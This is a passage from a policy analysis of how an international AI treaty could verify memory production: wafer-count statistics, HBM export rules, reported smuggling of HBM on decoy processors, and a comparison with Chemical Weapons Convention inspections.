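N is the total number of items, D is the number that are false, and β is the chance of missing all of them. The example fab's 290,000 wafers in process fill 11,600 carriers. Suppose the owner hides the loss of 2,500 wafers by listing 100 empty carriers as full. Inspectors would have to open 343 randomly chosen carriers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty one. If the owner instead took one wafer from each of 2,500 carriers, opening 14 would be enough, but inspectors would have to check every slot in them.

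The advantage of counting separate items is much smaller once the wafers are sawn into dies. A fab that finishes 1.2 million wafers a year produces more than a billion dies, most of them without any mark that an inspector could read quickly, so accounting for memory begins to resemble accounting for powder.

### A DRAM equivalent of the significant quantity

The figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is based on the physics of nuclear weapons, but no particular amount of memory makes an AI system dangerous, so a treaty would have to choose a unit. One candidate is the memory for 100,000 accelerators, because Scher and colleagues use a data centre of that size, measured in H100s, as an example of the very largest.

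At 80 gigabytes each, 100,000 accelerators need 8,000 terabytes of HBM. If an HBM wafer yields about one terabyte, that takes 8,000 wafers, or 0.03 per cent of the roughly 24.6 million that the four largest makers could start in a year. The same number of newer accelerators, with 288 gigabytes each, would need 28,800 wafers, or about 0.12 per cent.

The number of wafers also depends on what the fab makes and how well it makes it.

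| Memory from each wafer | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators with 80 GB | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 TB (rough estimate for CXMT's HBM) | 26,700 | 96,000 |
| 1 TB (HBM in the main example) | 8,000 | 28,800 |
| 3 TB (GDDR or LPDDR on a new node) | 2,700 | 9,600 |

A diverter who used GDDR or LPDDR would need only a third as many wafers as one who used HBM, though the resulting accelerators would be slower. Manufacturing losses would increase the number of wafers needed. If only 70 per cent of finished accelerators worked, the 8,000 HBM wafers would become about 11,400. The diverter would also need a processor for each accelerator, which the DRAM wafer count does not cover.

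The unit would also need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, about 3,700 accelerators could do the training that now takes 100,000, and their memory would come from about 300 HBM wafers. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research partly to slow this trend. Without such restrictions, inspectors under a DRAM treaty would have to look for smaller and smaller diversions.

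### The smallest loss at one fab

Suppose a fab starts 1.2 million wafers a year, and inspectors can balance its accounts with a standard error of 1 per cent, as at a plutonium reprocessing plant. That is 12,000 wafers. Inspectors would raise the alarm at a shortfall of about 19,700 wafers, and the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 39,500. At one terabyte per wafer, a loss of that size would supply enough HBM for roughly 490,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

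A fab with good counters should do much better than 1 per cent. The table shows how much difference that would make. The last column uses Intel's largest LPDDR cards and three terabytes per wafer.

| Standard error | Smallest detectable loss (wafers a year) | 80 GB HBM accelerators | 288 GB HBM accelerators | 480 GB LPDDR cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39,500 | 490,000 | 137,000 | 247,000 |
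| 0.2% | 7,900 | 99,000 | 27,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,900 | 49,000 | 14,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 390 | 4,900 | 1,400 | 2,500 |

To detect the loss of 8,000 wafers in a year, inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.2 per cent, which seems achievable. If a sensor misses one wafer in 1,000 at random, it will miss about 1,200 in a year. Once inspectors know this miss rate, they can correct for it, leaving an error of about 35 wafers.

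Mistakes with whole carriers are a bigger worry. Suppose that 100 times a year the system either misses a full carrier or counts one twice, with equal chances of each. Many of these mistakes cancel out, leaving a typical error of 250 wafers, or 0.02 per cent. The smallest detectable loss would then be about 820 wafers, enough HBM for 10,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. These error rates are invented, and nobody will know the real ones until inspectors have tried the system in a working fab.

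Errors that always go in the same direction are more dangerous because they don't cancel out. The IAEA calls them systematic and warns that repeating a measurement does not reduce them. For example, a sensor might consistently miss reclaimed wafers because polishing has made them thinner. An owner who discovered this could use reclaimed wafers for undeclared production. To find such weaknesses, inspectors should regularly pass known numbers of different types of wafer through every counter.

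### Slow diversions, quick ones and false alarms

With a 1 per cent error, the example fab's count for one quarter would typically be wrong by 3,000 wafers. Inspectors would raise an alarm only if the gap exceeded about 4,900 wafers, so the gap of 2,500 would not trigger one. With a 0.1 per cent error, the threshold would fall to about 500 wafers, and the same gap would trigger an alarm because it is five times that size.

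An owner could stay below the limit by removing a small number of wafers at a time. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, and keeps a running total of unexplained differences partly to catch it. If an owner removed 2,000 wafers every quarter, the missing wafers would add up while random errors partly cancelled. With a 1 per cent error each quarter, the running total would take about six years to meet the 95 per cent detection standard. With a 0.3 per cent error, it would take three quarters. A running total is useful only if the individual counts are fairly good, and it can't distinguish a steady diversion from a counting error that repeats every quarter.

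Companies with several fabs could also spread the loss across them. If inspectors judged seven fabs of this size separately, with a 1 per cent error at each, the fabs could lose a total of up to 276,000 wafers a year without the loss at any one fab being large enough to detect. Adding the seven balances would lower this limit to about 104,000, if the errors at different fabs were independent. Inspectors should therefore calculate a balance for each company and each country as well as for each fab.

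Nuclear inspectors decide how often to count material based on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this would take about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. According to Lyman, its traditional goals for detecting a diversion were one month for separated plutonium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Memory has similar stages. A finished HBM stack could be in an accelerator within weeks, a finished wafer still needs cutting and stacking, and a blank wafer needs another three months in the fab. A monthly count of finished stacks and a quarterly balance of wafers would roughly match those delays.

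More frequent checks produce more false alarms. The four largest DRAM makers' combined capacity equals that of about 20 fabs of the example's size, so quarterly checks would mean 80 balances a year. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about four honest fabs a year would come under suspicion. At the rate of around 1 per cent that the IAEA generally prefers, fewer than one would. But the lower rate would raise the smallest annual loss that inspectors could reliably detect, from 39,500 wafers to about 47,700 at a fab with a 1 per cent error.

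Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in exchange for a better chance of catching real losses. The case for doing so is stronger at a memory fab, as long as the first response to an alarm is only a recount. Four extra recounts a year would be little work for an industry of this size, but making a public accusation after each alarm could wreck the treaty.

### A perfect wafer count with a false yield

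Even a perfect wafer count would leave room for a large diversion if inspectors had to accept the owner's word on yield. Suppose the fab starts and finishes 1.2 million wafers a year, and the owner declares that 80 per cent of the dies work when the true figure is 85 per cent. The undeclared working dies would equal the total number of dies on 60,000 wafers. At the true yield, it takes about 70,600 wafers to produce that many working dies.

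The owner would thus have hidden the good output of 70,600 wafers without removing any from the count. That is nearly twice the smallest loss detectable with a 1 per cent counting error. If the fab made only HBM, the hidden memory could supply about 880,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. At three terabytes per wafer, hidden GDDR or LPDDR could supply about 2.6 million accelerators of that capacity, or about 440,000 of Intel's 480-gigabyte cards.

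In nuclear accounting, the IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries such as discarded material that an operator can adjust until the balance comes out right (MUF stands for material unaccounted for). Rejected dies would be the easiest entry for a memory company to adjust, because a fab produces so many. In this example, the owner would declare about 240 million rejects a year but have only 180 million. If inspectors kept all rejects in a locked cage, the cage would hold about seven tonnes less silicon than it should, unless the owner made up the difference with other scrap.

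Retesting wafers before they are sawn would be a better check. An owner could hide the good dies by declaring 70,600 whole wafers worthless. By the agency's sampling formula, inspectors who retested 51 randomly chosen wafers would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of these. For the same chance of catching a scheme with 8,000 wafers, they would have to retest about 450. The owner might instead mark a few good dies as bad on every wafer, but then retesting any wafer could reveal the false marking. A few hundred retests a year at each large fab would therefore close most of the gap, if inspectors controlled the test settings.

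### Which violations would show

The count works best against violations that require a lot of silicon. The following cases use either the example fab or a secret fab with a fifth of its output.

| Violation | Extra or missing wafers a year | Would the count reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A half-idle fab secretly runs at 95% of capacity | 540,000 extra | Yes, from wafers entering the fab |
| A secret fab starts 20,000 wafers a month | 240,000 extra | Only through sales of blank wafers |
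| A fab secretly expands by 5% | 60,000 extra | Yes, even with a 1% error |
| An owner removes 2,000 wafers a quarter | 8,000 missing | Within a year if the error is about 0.4% or less |
| An owner understates yield by 5 percentage points | None | No |
| An owner sells phone memory for use in accelerators | None | No |

A secret fab would not appear in any declared fab's balance, but it would still need 240,000 blank wafers a year. That is about 2 per cent of the sales of Eswin, the large Chinese supplier, which sells more than 12 million a year. Inspectors could reliably detect a diversion of that size if they accounted for Eswin's wafers with a standard error of about 0.6 per cent. Good sales records should be more accurate than that, but the supplier might be helping its government to cheat.

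Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments gave inspectors much stronger powers to investigate suspicious sites. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest of the resulting inspection systems. DRAM negotiators should not focus so much on reducing the counting error from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent that they neglect the power to inspect a suspicious building.

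### Comparison with the clusters in draft treaties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s. The memory for that many chips would come from little more than one HBM wafer, far less than a wafer count could detect.

The table extends their calculation for 16 H100s to larger clusters, on the generous assumption that efficiency doesn't fall as clusters grow. It also shows how hard they think a data centre of each size would be to find.

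| H100s in the cluster | HBM wafers needed | Time to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 8 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 80 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 800 | 28 hours | Intelligence services could probably locate it |
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 3 hours | Hard to hide |

About 390 H100s could complete a banned training run in a month. Their memory would require 31 HBM wafers, slightly more than one full carrier. The same amount of LPDDR would require about 10 wafers, though accelerators using it would probably take longer to finish the run. No realistic count of 1.2 million wafers could detect either diversion.

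A wafer count would also be of little use for finding a single hidden data centre. With a 0.1 per cent error, the smallest diversion inspectors could detect would be enough HBM for 49,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 accelerators from its construction and power use.

The count would be more useful if a state spread its accelerators over many small sites. For example, 490 sites with 1,000 accelerators each might all escape notice, but together they would need the memory from about 39,000 HBM wafers. Inspectors could detect a diversion of that size even with a counting error close to 1 per cent. The count could set an upper limit on a state's secret AI capacity, while inspectors relied on other methods to find individual clusters. That limit would cover only memory made after the treaty began.

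### Memory that already exists

Before a treaty took effect, companies would already have sold large amounts of memory that no inspector had counted. Samsung and SK Hynix alone planned to ship about 3.9 million terabytes of HBM in 2026. If the treaty's first inventory missed 1 per cent of that, about 39,000 terabytes would go uncounted. An owner could divert the same amount from an all-HBM fab in a year before a count with a 1 per cent error would reliably detect the loss.

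China's stockpile of 13 million Samsung HBM stacks would contain about 208,000 terabytes if each stack held 16 gigabytes, which fits an older generation of HBM. Diverting that much from the example fab at the limit of detection would take more than five years. Many of the stacks are probably in working accelerators by now, where inspectors would have to look for them.

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, making the old ones less important to find. They reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Their draft gives states 120 days to locate their clusters, gather them in declared facilities and register them.

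Their reply is even more convincing for memory. A stolen wafer is useful only after someone has cut it, packaged the dies and obtained processors to go with them. An accelerator bought before the treaty already has both memory and a processor, so its owner can use it immediately. In the treaty's first few years, undeclared accelerators would therefore probably be a greater danger than wafers missing from declared fabs. New production would matter more as those accelerators failed or became too slow to compete, unless better algorithms kept them useful.

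Ordinary memory, unlike HBM, is far too plentiful to inventory. If HBM makes up 9 per cent of the memory the industry ships, total output in 2026 will be at least 43 million terabytes. The 8,000 terabytes for 100,000 accelerators would be less than 0.02 per cent of that. A state could buy that much LPDDR or GDDR on the open market before the treaty began and store it, or later have recyclers remove it from old phones and graphics cards. It would still need accelerators designed for that memory. The first inventory should therefore begin with finished accelerators and loose HBM stacks, then cover large commercial stocks of other DRAM, and leave out the memory inside phones and PCs.

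## Choosing between total output and tracking by memory type

Counting wafers can't reveal the loss of one or two, yet one or two wafers hold enough memory for the smallest AI cluster that draft treaties would regulate. Tracking individual HBM stacks could, in principle, reveal such a loss. Sixteen H100s contain 80 stacks, and if every stack has its own record, inspectors can ask where each one went. To track memory this way, a treaty needs a legal definition of each memory type, a way to identify individual units, and records that cover each unit from the factory to its installation in a machine and its eventual scrapping.

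### How American law defines HBM

The United States has done part of this since December 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of HBM. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to Macau or to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers most HBM made in foreign factories, because those factories use American technology.

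The bureau defines HBM by its "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth of a stack in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Anything above 2 counts as HBM, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that designers could not escape the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The table gives estimated densities for current memory types, based on typical speeds and approximate areas.

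| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip | 8 | 90 | 0.1 |
| LPDDR5X package | 68 | 175 | 0.4 |
| GDDR7 chip | 128 | 170 | 0.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM4 stack | 2,800 | 130 | 22 |

The limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre falls in a wide gap between HBM and other memory, so the definition is clear for now. It would also cover memory that reaches HBM speeds through fewer data lines. Its weakness is that exporters must use the area of the package when a stack sits inside one. On a literal reading, a company could bring one HBM3E stack, at about 1,200 gigabytes per second, below the limit by putting it in a package measuring 25 by 25 millimetres.

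The same rule also defines "advanced-node" DRAM, and this definition covers every memory type. The bureau uses it to decide which fabs may not receive certain equipment. DRAM qualifies if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The bureau dropped its earlier test, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, because fabs could fit in more memory with compact cells or stacking without printing finer lines. A conventional 6F² cell at 18 nanometres has an area of about 0.0019 square micrometres, so the new limit roughly matches the old one for that design. A 4F² cell, like the one CXMT is preparing, would qualify at any half-pitch below about 22 nanometres.

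Even this careful text is inconsistent. Its limit is in gigabits, but companies that follow one of its notes would measure capacity in gigabytes and get a number one-eighth as large. A treaty body that tracked four types of memory would have to write and revise at least four such definitions.

### Following a stack from factory to scrap

One American export rule already requires companies to count HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets American and allied companies send slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in China without a licence. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly from the seller, who must ship it straight to the plant, with no distributors involved.

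If the plant belongs to a company from outside the United States and its allies, it must send the finished chips back. The exporter then checks that they contain as many HBM units as it shipped. If the two counts differ by more than 1 per cent, the exporter has to resolve the difference before it sends more, or report it to the bureau within 60 days. The bureau expected about ten such reports a year.

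A 1% tolerance is reasonable for a few shipments of older memory but too generous for a treaty. It would allow 100 stacks to go missing from a shipment of 10,000, enough for 12 accelerators with eight stacks each, and over a million from an annual output of more than 100 million.

Identifying individual HBM stacks would make a stricter rule practical. Each stack carries an electronic serial number that test equipment can read, so inspectors would not have to rely on external markings. Teardowns can also identify the maker. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights found Samsung and SK Hynix parts in several of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. But identifying a stack's maker doesn't show who sold it to Huawei. To trace that, the manufacturer would have to record which customer received each serial number.

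The American rule requires no equivalent record of installation or disposal. Once HBM is part of a larger product, only the rules for that product apply. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) reports that brokers in China sell HBM taken from old Nvidia accelerators, as well as surplus stock from cancelled projects. A treaty would therefore need data-centre owners to report the serial numbers of the HBM they scrap, and someone would have to watch the destruction.

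### Stockpiles and decoy processors

The bureau announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month. It puts Samsung's total at 11.4 million and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung and says the American government had signalled for nine months that controls were coming.

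The monthly figure deserves some caution. At 16 gigabytes per stack, 7 million stacks would hold 112,000 terabytes, while Samsung's average for 2025 was only about 42,000 terabytes a month. If the figure is right, Samsung must have sold a large amount from inventory, which is possible because it was struggling to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers at the time.

A treaty with a long gap between signature and enforcement would invite the same rush to buy. Negotiators could weaken the incentive by making the first inventory cover every stack sold since a date before the talks began. Only counting wafers gives buyers less reason to hurry because it doesn't restrict later purchases, although a ceiling on output would.

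After the controls took effect, traders used an exemption for packages that combine HBM with a processor. The HBM rule does not cover such a package if its "dominant function" is processing, and whether it needs a licence then depends on the processor's speed. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, reported that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to the chip design firm Faraday. Faraday had a packaging company attach the memory to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die and shipped the result to China. Patel and colleagues believed that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder so that buyers could easily remove the memory. In September 2025 they thought this route had closed, because the revenue of the companies involved had returned to normal.

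A similar trade was flourishing by November 2026. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* relays an investigation by the news site The Information. One smuggler ran a chip design firm, which gave him a reason to order HBM in volume. The firm's processors were too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attached the HBM to these processors, and the packages went to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers then carried them into mainland China in luggage and car boots.

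Workshops in Shenzhen heat the packages until the solder softens, then lift off the memory. Heating them too quickly or for too long can warp or crack the stacks, according to SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, but high prices make up for the losses. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* quotes a broker who said the price of an HBM3E stack had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. An accelerator uses six to eight stacks.

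TechRadar doubts that the exemption covers such packages, since almost all their value is in the memory. The bureau had foreseen a simpler version of the trick and kept its controls on HBM attached to a logic die that serves only as an interface. But identifying a package's "dominant function" takes judgement, and a customs officer can't easily do it by looking at a sealed package. A treaty could avoid the question by counting every HBM stack, whatever is attached to it.

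American regulators tightened their rules on packaging firms in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This may not close the gap. The new rules concern advanced chips, and smugglers choose decoy processors because those processors are not advanced.

Wafer monitoring would not have exposed either scheme. Samsung and SK Hynix made the memory in known fabs and sold it openly, so the accounts would have included every wafer. The diversion began after the memory left the factory, and tracing it from there would have required records of individual units.

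### Billions of chips or about 20 fabs

Unit records are practical for HBM because there are relatively few stacks. Memory makers usually report revenue and bit growth rather than chip counts, so the other figures in this table are rough estimates. They are based on likely device sales and the industry's total output of about 43 million terabytes in 2026.

| Type | Basis of the estimate | Units a year |
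|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | Samsung's and SK Hynix's planned 3.9 million terabytes, at 24–36 GB each | 110–160 million |
| GDDR chips | 60 million graphics processors and consoles, with ten chips each | 600 million |
| LPDDR packages | 1.2 billion phones, plus laptops, tablets and cars | 1.5 billion |
| DDR chips | The remaining 26 million terabytes, at 2 GB each | 13 billion |

The total is about 15 billion units, or 480 a second. The DDR figure could easily be wrong by a third, because many cheap devices use smaller chips and servers often use larger ones. Even then, HBM would still be around 1 per cent of the total. An inspectorate could therefore record every HBM stack with about a hundredth of the effort needed to record all four types.

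Tracking memory modules instead of chips could reduce the DDR count to perhaps a billion. But anyone with a hot-air tool can remove the chips from a module, as the Shenzhen workshops do with much more delicate HBM. The records would also have to cover phones and laptops as they pass through repair shops and second-hand markets worldwide.

By comparison, the four largest DRAM makers have the capacity of about 20 large fabs and could start about 25 million wafers a year. One wafer record therefore replaces about 600 unit records, and the inspectorate does not have to track memory after it leaves the factory.

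### Six points of comparison

| | Total-output monitoring | Tracking by type |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators without HBM | Counts their memory but can't tell it from phone or PC memory | Misses them unless the treaty also tracks GDDR, LPDDR and DDR |
| Sensitivity | Hundreds or thousands of wafers at each fab | Possibly a few dozen stacks |
| Resistance to relabelling | Strong | Weak near the edge of each definition |
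| Intrusiveness | Concentrated in the fabs | Spread among packagers, data centres and recyclers |
| Cost to consumer electronics | Low for a count, high for a ceiling | Low for HBM, very high for all four types |
| States outside the treaty | A secret or foreign fab escapes the count | Foreign buyers and packagers can break the chain of records |

How much the first row matters depends on how good accelerators without HBM become. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China could fall back on GDDR or LPDDR, but that neither would suit leading language models or large-scale inference. That judgement remains plausible for training, but Intel's 480-gigabyte LPDDR card makes it look less certain for inference.

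Type-based rules are vulnerable to relabelling because they attach legal consequences to a name or number. A maker could produce memory with a density of 1.9 and sell it as something other than HBM. Monitoring total output avoids this problem, since renaming a product doesn't change how many wafers a fab starts, but it doesn't show what the wafers become.

Neither approach works well if an important producer stays outside the treaty. Three companies make 97 per cent of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers, so a treaty body could begin tracking HBM with the cooperation of South Korea, the United States and the countries where their companies have factories, but this would leave out China's CXMT. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. AI Frontiers gives a figure of about 7 million, which also includes other Chinese makers. Without access to Chinese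 fabs, the treaty body could not check either estimate. It would also miss CXMT's ordinary DRAM, which makes up a much larger share of world output than its HBM does.

Companies would worry about confidentiality under either system. Inspectors would learn how busy a fab is from wafer accounts and who its customers are from unit records. South Korean companies refused to give customer data to Washington in 2021, so they might well find unit records harder to accept.

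### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses a similar problem. A few chemicals are weapons or close to becoming weapons, but thousands of ordinary chemical plants could make dangerous substances if their owners switched products. The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and has a separate category for plants that make other organic chemicals.

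| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams at most permitted laboratories | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
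| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents, plastics ingredients and drugs | 200 tonnes at one site, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine at one plant | 200 tonnes |

Owners of scheduled chemicals declare the amount of each one. A site in the last category reports its approximate total output, in broad bands such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and doesn't have to list every product. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice and normally stay for no more than a day.

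In the years before the Covid pandemic, the organisation that enforces the convention made 241 industrial inspections a year, 169 of them at these other plants. It had more than 4,000 such plants to choose from, so each could expect a visit about once every 25 years on average.

The convention's review conferences in 2008 and 2013 discussed how to choose the sites better. Inspectors had found that some plants had equipment their owners could quickly adapt to make scheduled chemicals, while many others made one harmless product in bulk. The declarations gave too few details to tell the two kinds apart, so inspectors spent part of their time at plants of little interest.

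A DRAM treaty could treat HBM and finished accelerators like scheduled chemicals and track each unit. Fabs that make phone or PC memory would declare only their total output, like the other organic plants. They should also declare equipment that would let them make HBM, especially tools for through-silicon vias, to avoid the convention's difficulty in choosing sites to inspect. Inspectors would have a much easier job than chemical inspectors because they could visit every large DRAM fab several times a year.

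The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention supports a modest version of total-output monitoring. Inspectors at other organic chemical plants mainly check that no scheduled chemicals are present and don't try to account for every tonne, so the convention is no evidence that inspectors could account for a fab's wafers to within 0.1 per cent. It is better evidence that governments will accept occasional visits to ordinary factories to protect a stricter system for a few dangerous products.

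The convention bars members from trading Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with non-members and requires a certificate of the intended use before they export Schedule 3 chemicals to them. A DRAM treaty could similarly ban HBM exports to non-members and require such certificates for very large orders of LPDDR or GDDR. The convention's members also had to decide when a mixture counts as a scheduled chemical, and they set the limit for Schedule 3 declarations at 30 per cent. HBM attached to a decoy processor raises the same question, but inspectors can settle it more simply by counting each stack separately.

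### A ceiling on total wafers

The most restrictive design would cap the number of DRAM wafers started worldwide. The strongest argument for it is that companies could not get around the cap by switching memory types. AI companies need ever more memory, so a firm ceiling would slow the growth of every kind of accelerator, including unannounced designs. Inspectors would enforce one number per fab instead of thousands of product rules.

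The obvious objection to using total output is the harm to everyone else who buys memory. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) reports that the value of world memory exports reached a record in April 2026, while the volume was about the same as a year earlier. The industry's growth was therefore coming from higher prices. Phone and PC shipments were flat or slightly down, which SemiAnalysis thought was probably because of expensive parts such as memory.

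A ceiling would make this worse because it limits total output without controlling who gets the memory. Suppose data centres buy 60 per cent of world output, in the middle of CSIS's range, and a ceiling cuts the total by 10 per cent. If data centres outbid everyone else and keep their full supply, other buyers lose a quarter of theirs. If data centres' share is 70 per cent, other buyers lose a third. People who needed a cheap phone, a school laptop or a car would be hurt by a policy meant for AI companies, which might lose nothing.

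Merely freezing capacity would also prevent a large planned expansion. Wang and colleagues expect the four largest makers to add 665,000 monthly wafer starts in 2027 and 2028. A freeze at the level projected for the end of 2026 would leave the world with about a quarter less capacity at the end of 2028 than those makers plan to have.

Supporters could reply that memory supply can grow even under a freeze on wafer output, because newer nodes get more memory from each wafer. Supplies for phones could keep growing for years, but so could supplies for accelerators. If negotiators lowered the ceiling to offset this growth, the damage to consumers would return. They could instead reserve part of the output for phones and PCs, but inspectors would then have to track memory by type and check where it went, which the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

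A ceiling on total output is also a poor way to limit accelerators, because the memory for 100,000 of them takes only around 0.1 per cent of the world's DRAM wafers, or less. Even a painful cut of 10 per cent would leave enough memory for a vast number of accelerators. The case against a ceiling is very strong during a shortage like that of 2026. A ceiling makes more sense as an emergency power for members to use if they have already agreed to stop expanding AI and find that other controls are failing.

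### Total output as a check on HBM accounts

A less disruptive design would track every HBM stack without capping total DRAM wafer output. The inspectorate would use the total wafer count to check whether the makers' HBM reports were complete, so a company hiding HBM production would have to falsify both its HBM and its wafer accounts.

A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month might declare 30,000 of them as HBM. If it secretly used 33,000 for HBM and declared the extra 3,000 as phone memory, its total would still be correct. At one terabyte per wafer, the hidden wafers would provide about 83,000 stacks of 36 gigabytes. But the fab would have about 5,250 terabytes less phone memory to sell than its declaration implies, a shortfall of roughly 4 per cent. The owner would have to falsify yields or sales records to explain the shortfall, and inspectors could compare both with samples from the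 production line.

Tracking total wafer output could help reveal a secret HBM plant, because an unexplained shortage of wafers at a declared fab could be the first sign that one exists. Inspectors could instead watch only the equipment for making and stacking HBM, since every stack has to pass through it. That would be cheaper at known plants, but it would miss a secret one.

The smuggling cases raise a more serious objection. Companies produced those stacks legally, reported them as HBM and sold them, so the wafer check would have found nothing wrong. The unit account should therefore continue to track stacks after they are sold. A chip design firm that ordered 10,000 stacks would have to show inspectors where they were, and a customer with no working computers would have difficulty explaining its purchases. Smugglers might respond by buying accelerators that already contain HBM and taking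 them apart, so the records would need to cover dismantling too.

This design still does not cover accelerators that use other memory. That may be acceptable for a treaty focused on the largest training runs over the next few years, but the design would be a poor choice for a permanent treaty.

### Fab capacity combined with accounts of accelerator processors

The third design would track processors instead of memory. Every accelerator needs a processor, and there are far fewer processors than memory chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei, China's leading accelerator maker, would ship 805,000 Ascend units in 2025. Inspectors would count accelerator processors individually at the fab, the packaging plant and the data centre. For DRAM, they would monitor only buildings, tools and major expansions, and would do a full wafer count if they found reason for suspicion.

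American export rules show why a rule based on processor performance would cover accelerators without HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security rates a processor by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A rating of 4,800 or more puts it in the most restricted group. Intel's LPDDR card, with 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, would have a rating of about 10,400 if Intel's figure doesn't rely on skipping zeros in the data. At that rating, the processor rule would cover the card even though the HBM rule doesn't.

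The bureau's newest control is also based on processing speed, regardless of memory type. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of this rating. By the same formula, that is about 760 H100s or 1,150 of Intel's cards.

The same rule could be a model for tracking the processors themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip fabs and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". This makes a small number of factories responsible for knowing their customers, but it can also hurt legitimate firms. For example, designers headquartered in Israel can't become "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they are already approved.

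Accounting for processors can also fail. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei violated export controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, which gave it more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. TSMC is probably the most closely watched chipmaker in the world, so this is a strong objection to monitoring logic chips alone.

Huawei had the dies but then ran short of HBM, which limited the damage from the failure to control the dies. This shortage is the best evidence for monitoring memory as well. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910C accelerators the next year if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 without foreign supplies. By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Huawei was telling customers to find their own HBM for its next accelerator.

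This evidence supports tracking HBM more than it supports monitoring all DRAM. Huawei's customers were willing to pay $4,000 for a smuggled HBM stack even though CXMT was making large amounts of ordinary memory in China. They would have had little reason to pay that much if LPDDR had been a satisfactory substitute. The best version of the third design would therefore also track individual HBM stacks and monitor general DRAM capacity as a warning system.

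The warning would matter most if designers began to switch. Suppose LPDDR output rose by 20 per cent while sales of phones and laptops stayed flat. The extra 300 million packages, at 8 gigabytes each, would be enough for 5 million of Intel's largest cards. Inspectors could ask logic fabs whether they had made 5 million processors for those cards. If the fabs had not, the memory might be in warehouses or ordinary servers. If they had made the processors but no data centre had declared them, inspectors would know to look for undeclared data centres.
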